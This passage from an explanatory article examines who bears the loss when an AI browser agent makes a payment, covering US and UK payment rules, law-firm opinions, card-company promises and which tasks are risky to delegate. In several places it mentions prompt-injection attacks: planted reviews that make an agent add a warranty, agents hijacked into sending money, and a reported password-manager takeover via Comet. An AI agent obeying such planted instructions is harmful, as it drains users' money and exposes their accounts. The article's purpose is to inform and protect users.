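Card fraud is a better example of how people live with a risk. A stolen card number gives a thief access to one line of credit, and the bank can cancel and replace the card. When online shopping began in the 1990s, US law already limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The card networks later promised customers zero liability, partly to overcome worries about fraud. Merchants often paid for the losses. These protections can't explain all of the growth of online shopping, because low prices and wide choice also drew people in, but they made it much less risky to try an online shop.

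Early online shoppers also exposed far less than users of logged-in AI browsers do. A shopper who typed a card number into a bookshop's website risked that number, but the bookshop couldn't open the shopper's email or reset their other passwords.

Refunds lower the user's *L* in the formula. If the law caps the user's share of a $2,000 loss at $50, the user's expected cost in the bad case falls from $4 a task to 10 cents, and a bank or merchant covers the other $3.90. The comparison with card fraud therefore depends heavily on whether the same protection applies when an attacker makes the user's own agent pay.

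### Who pays in the United States

Regulation E, the US rule for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, covers debit cards and most payments between individuals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the online federal code (eCFR), caps the consumer's liability for such transfers at $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss, and at $500 after that. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it may also be liable for later losses that a report would have prevented.

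The definition has an exception that could apply to transfers made by AI browsers. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given.

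*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, applies this exception to AI. It considers the question largely settled between users and banks, because a user who gives their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for the result. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, is less confident and warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes.

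Goodwin's main example is an agent that makes a bad choice without being hijacked, by booking a flight with too little time to change planes. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a case closer to a hijacked agent. If a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to move money, the transfer is unauthorised, even though the consumer set up the wallet. The guidance also protects people who give a login code to a caller they believe works for their bank. Being careless doesn't increase a consumer's liability, and a contract can't take these rights away.

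A consumer could therefore argue that a criminal used the agent just as one used the hacked phone. The bank could answer that nobody broke into anything, and that the consumer chose to give an assistant access to the account. The rule's wording doesn't settle the dispute. A "person" must be a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify, but the company behind it might. However, if the card details never left the browser on the user's own computer, it is doubtful that the user gave them to that company.

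US law requires the bank to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer. This helps the consumer, but the bank's records would show a payment from the usual computer in a logged-in session. Any evidence that a web page had misled the agent would be in the browser maker's logs.

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. According to Goodwin, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that went beyond its instructions. But credit card customers can dispute charges for goods that never arrive or that they don't accept. Someone whose agent buys a watch from a fake shop therefore has a better chance of recovering the money with a credit card than with a debit card.

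### Who pays in Britain

The UK rules look more generous if the payment was unauthorised. Under regulation 76 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't consent to in the required way. If a card or other payment instrument was lost, stolen or misappropriated, regulation 77 lets the bank make the customer bear at most £35 of the loss. A customer who couldn't have detected the theft beforehand pays nothing, unless they acted fraudulently.

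Customers can lose this protection if they break their obligations about payment instruments and security details deliberately or through gross negligence. A bank might argue that letting an agent use a login was grossly negligent. But for most remote purchases, including online ones, customers are liable for an unauthorised payment only if they acted fraudulently. They are also protected if the rules required a strong identity check, such as a password plus a code, and their bank didn't ask for one.

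It remains unclear whether a user who tells an agent to shop has consented to whatever it buys. Ashurst, a law firm, notes that the EU directive behind these rules treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes agentic payment as a change from a single instruction to an ongoing mandate. A user who asks for a grinder under £60 has plainly not agreed to send £4,000 to a stranger, but it is harder to say whether they have agreed to a £12 warranty that the agent added because of a planted review.

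Malcolm Dowden, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), says that somebody must work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before anyone can allocate the loss. The same article reports a July speech in which Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that an agent who exceeds its remit normally becomes responsible for what it does, but that the agent has traditionally had to be a person or a company. He asked whether the user of an AI agent, which is neither, is responsible for everything it does. Holding the user responsible would make the law clearer, but it would put the cost of a hijack on the person least able to prevent it.

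Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* states that no specific guidance covers liability when an AI agent helps start a payment. In *Agentic payments*, the law firm Linklaters identifies prompt injection as a way to make an agent send unauthorised payments, and expects it to create additional liabilities for firms. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that consent and liability appeared to be on the agenda of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. The Treasury then consulted on whether the rules need to change, and the consultation closed on 6 October 2026.

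The table applies the existing rules on unauthorised payments to attacks like those in the demonstrations. The answers are based on a reading of the rules, not on court cases.

| What happens | US bank account or debit card | UK account or card |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gets a login code through the agent and makes a transfer | probably a refund, as after phishing | probably a refund, unless the user was grossly negligent |
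| The agent itself sends money to the criminal | disputed | a refund if giving the agent access did not amount to consent |
| The agent buys what the user wanted from a fake shop | probably no refund | probably no refund under these rules |
| The agent adds an unwanted warranty | probably no refund | unclear |

### Promises from card companies and AI companies

Contracts could fill some of the gaps in the law. On 14 April 2026, American Express announced protection for purchases made by AI agents. Its paper *The next generation of commerce* describes this as a future protection, limited to registered agents that send the company proof of what the customer intended to buy. It would cover charges caused by "AI agent error". Ordering the wrong size of coffee filter clearly fits that description, but a purchase that began with a criminal's instruction might not, since the customer never intended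 to buy anything. Fortune (2026) interpreted the move as a sign of interest in a market that consumers had so far been slow to enter.

According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. These records would help a victim show that an agent had gone beyond its instructions. But an AI browser that types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout may look just like its user to the shop and the bank, so it could bypass these requirements.

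Many users would expect the AI company to pay. In the SEON survey reported by The Paypers, 65% of the respondents with an opinion held that company responsible for a fraudulent transaction by its agent, and only 10% named the bank or card provider. No statute that Goodwin discusses settles a dispute between a user and the maker of an agent. Courts would have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive, and for a purchase as small as a £60 grinder, the lawsuit would cost far more than the item.

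Users of AI browsers don't yet have the dependable refunds that helped online shopping grow. Until courts, regulators or companies make refunds dependable, cautious users should assume they could bear the whole loss when the agent itself makes the payment.

### Which tasks the limit affects

The limit has least effect on tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo. Comparing grinders while logged out is one example, because the user still chooses what to buy. Letting an agent fill a basket adds little risk if the user checks the basket and makes the payment.

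Purchases can be reasonable to delegate if the payment method has a low cap. If the agent can pay only with a prepaid card holding £60, the most money the user can lose is £60, even if every page carries a successful attack. The agent would still know the delivery address, and a shop account could reveal past orders. A credit card puts more money at risk but lets the user dispute undelivered goods. In both cases the user has to check the receipt or statement, because they can't cancel an unwanted warranty, for example, unless they notice it.

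Delegating bank transfers is harder to justify. They can move much larger sums, the money may be gone within minutes, and a US victim may have to argue over whether the agent counted as someone they had given access to. Users can remove much of this risk by checking the amount and recipient in a separate banking app before approving each transfer there, but that takes about as much effort as making the transfer themselves, so the agent saves little time.

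The limit is strictest for email and anything else that can reset passwords. The *L* for an inbox includes the contents of every message and the value of every account recoverable through it. Anybody can send an email, so an attacker can easily raise *q* for a chosen victim without waiting for the agent to visit a planted page. Password managers belong in the same group, as Zenity's takeover of one through Comet showed.

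Users can weaken the link between email and their other accounts. A second address used only for shopping would let an agent find order confirmations and discount codes without reaching the main inbox. It shouldn't be the recovery address for a bank or anything else important. Getting login codes from an app on a separate phone keeps them out of email, where an agent could read them, though the rest of the inbox remains exposed.

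Better defences could make some of these tasks safer to delegate. An agent that can only display a summary of the inbox, and cannot open links, send messages or use other accounts, has no direct way to pass on what it reads, though the user should still check anything important in the original message. Answering email without supervision is much harder to make safe, because the agent has to interpret messages from strangers, use private information and send replies.
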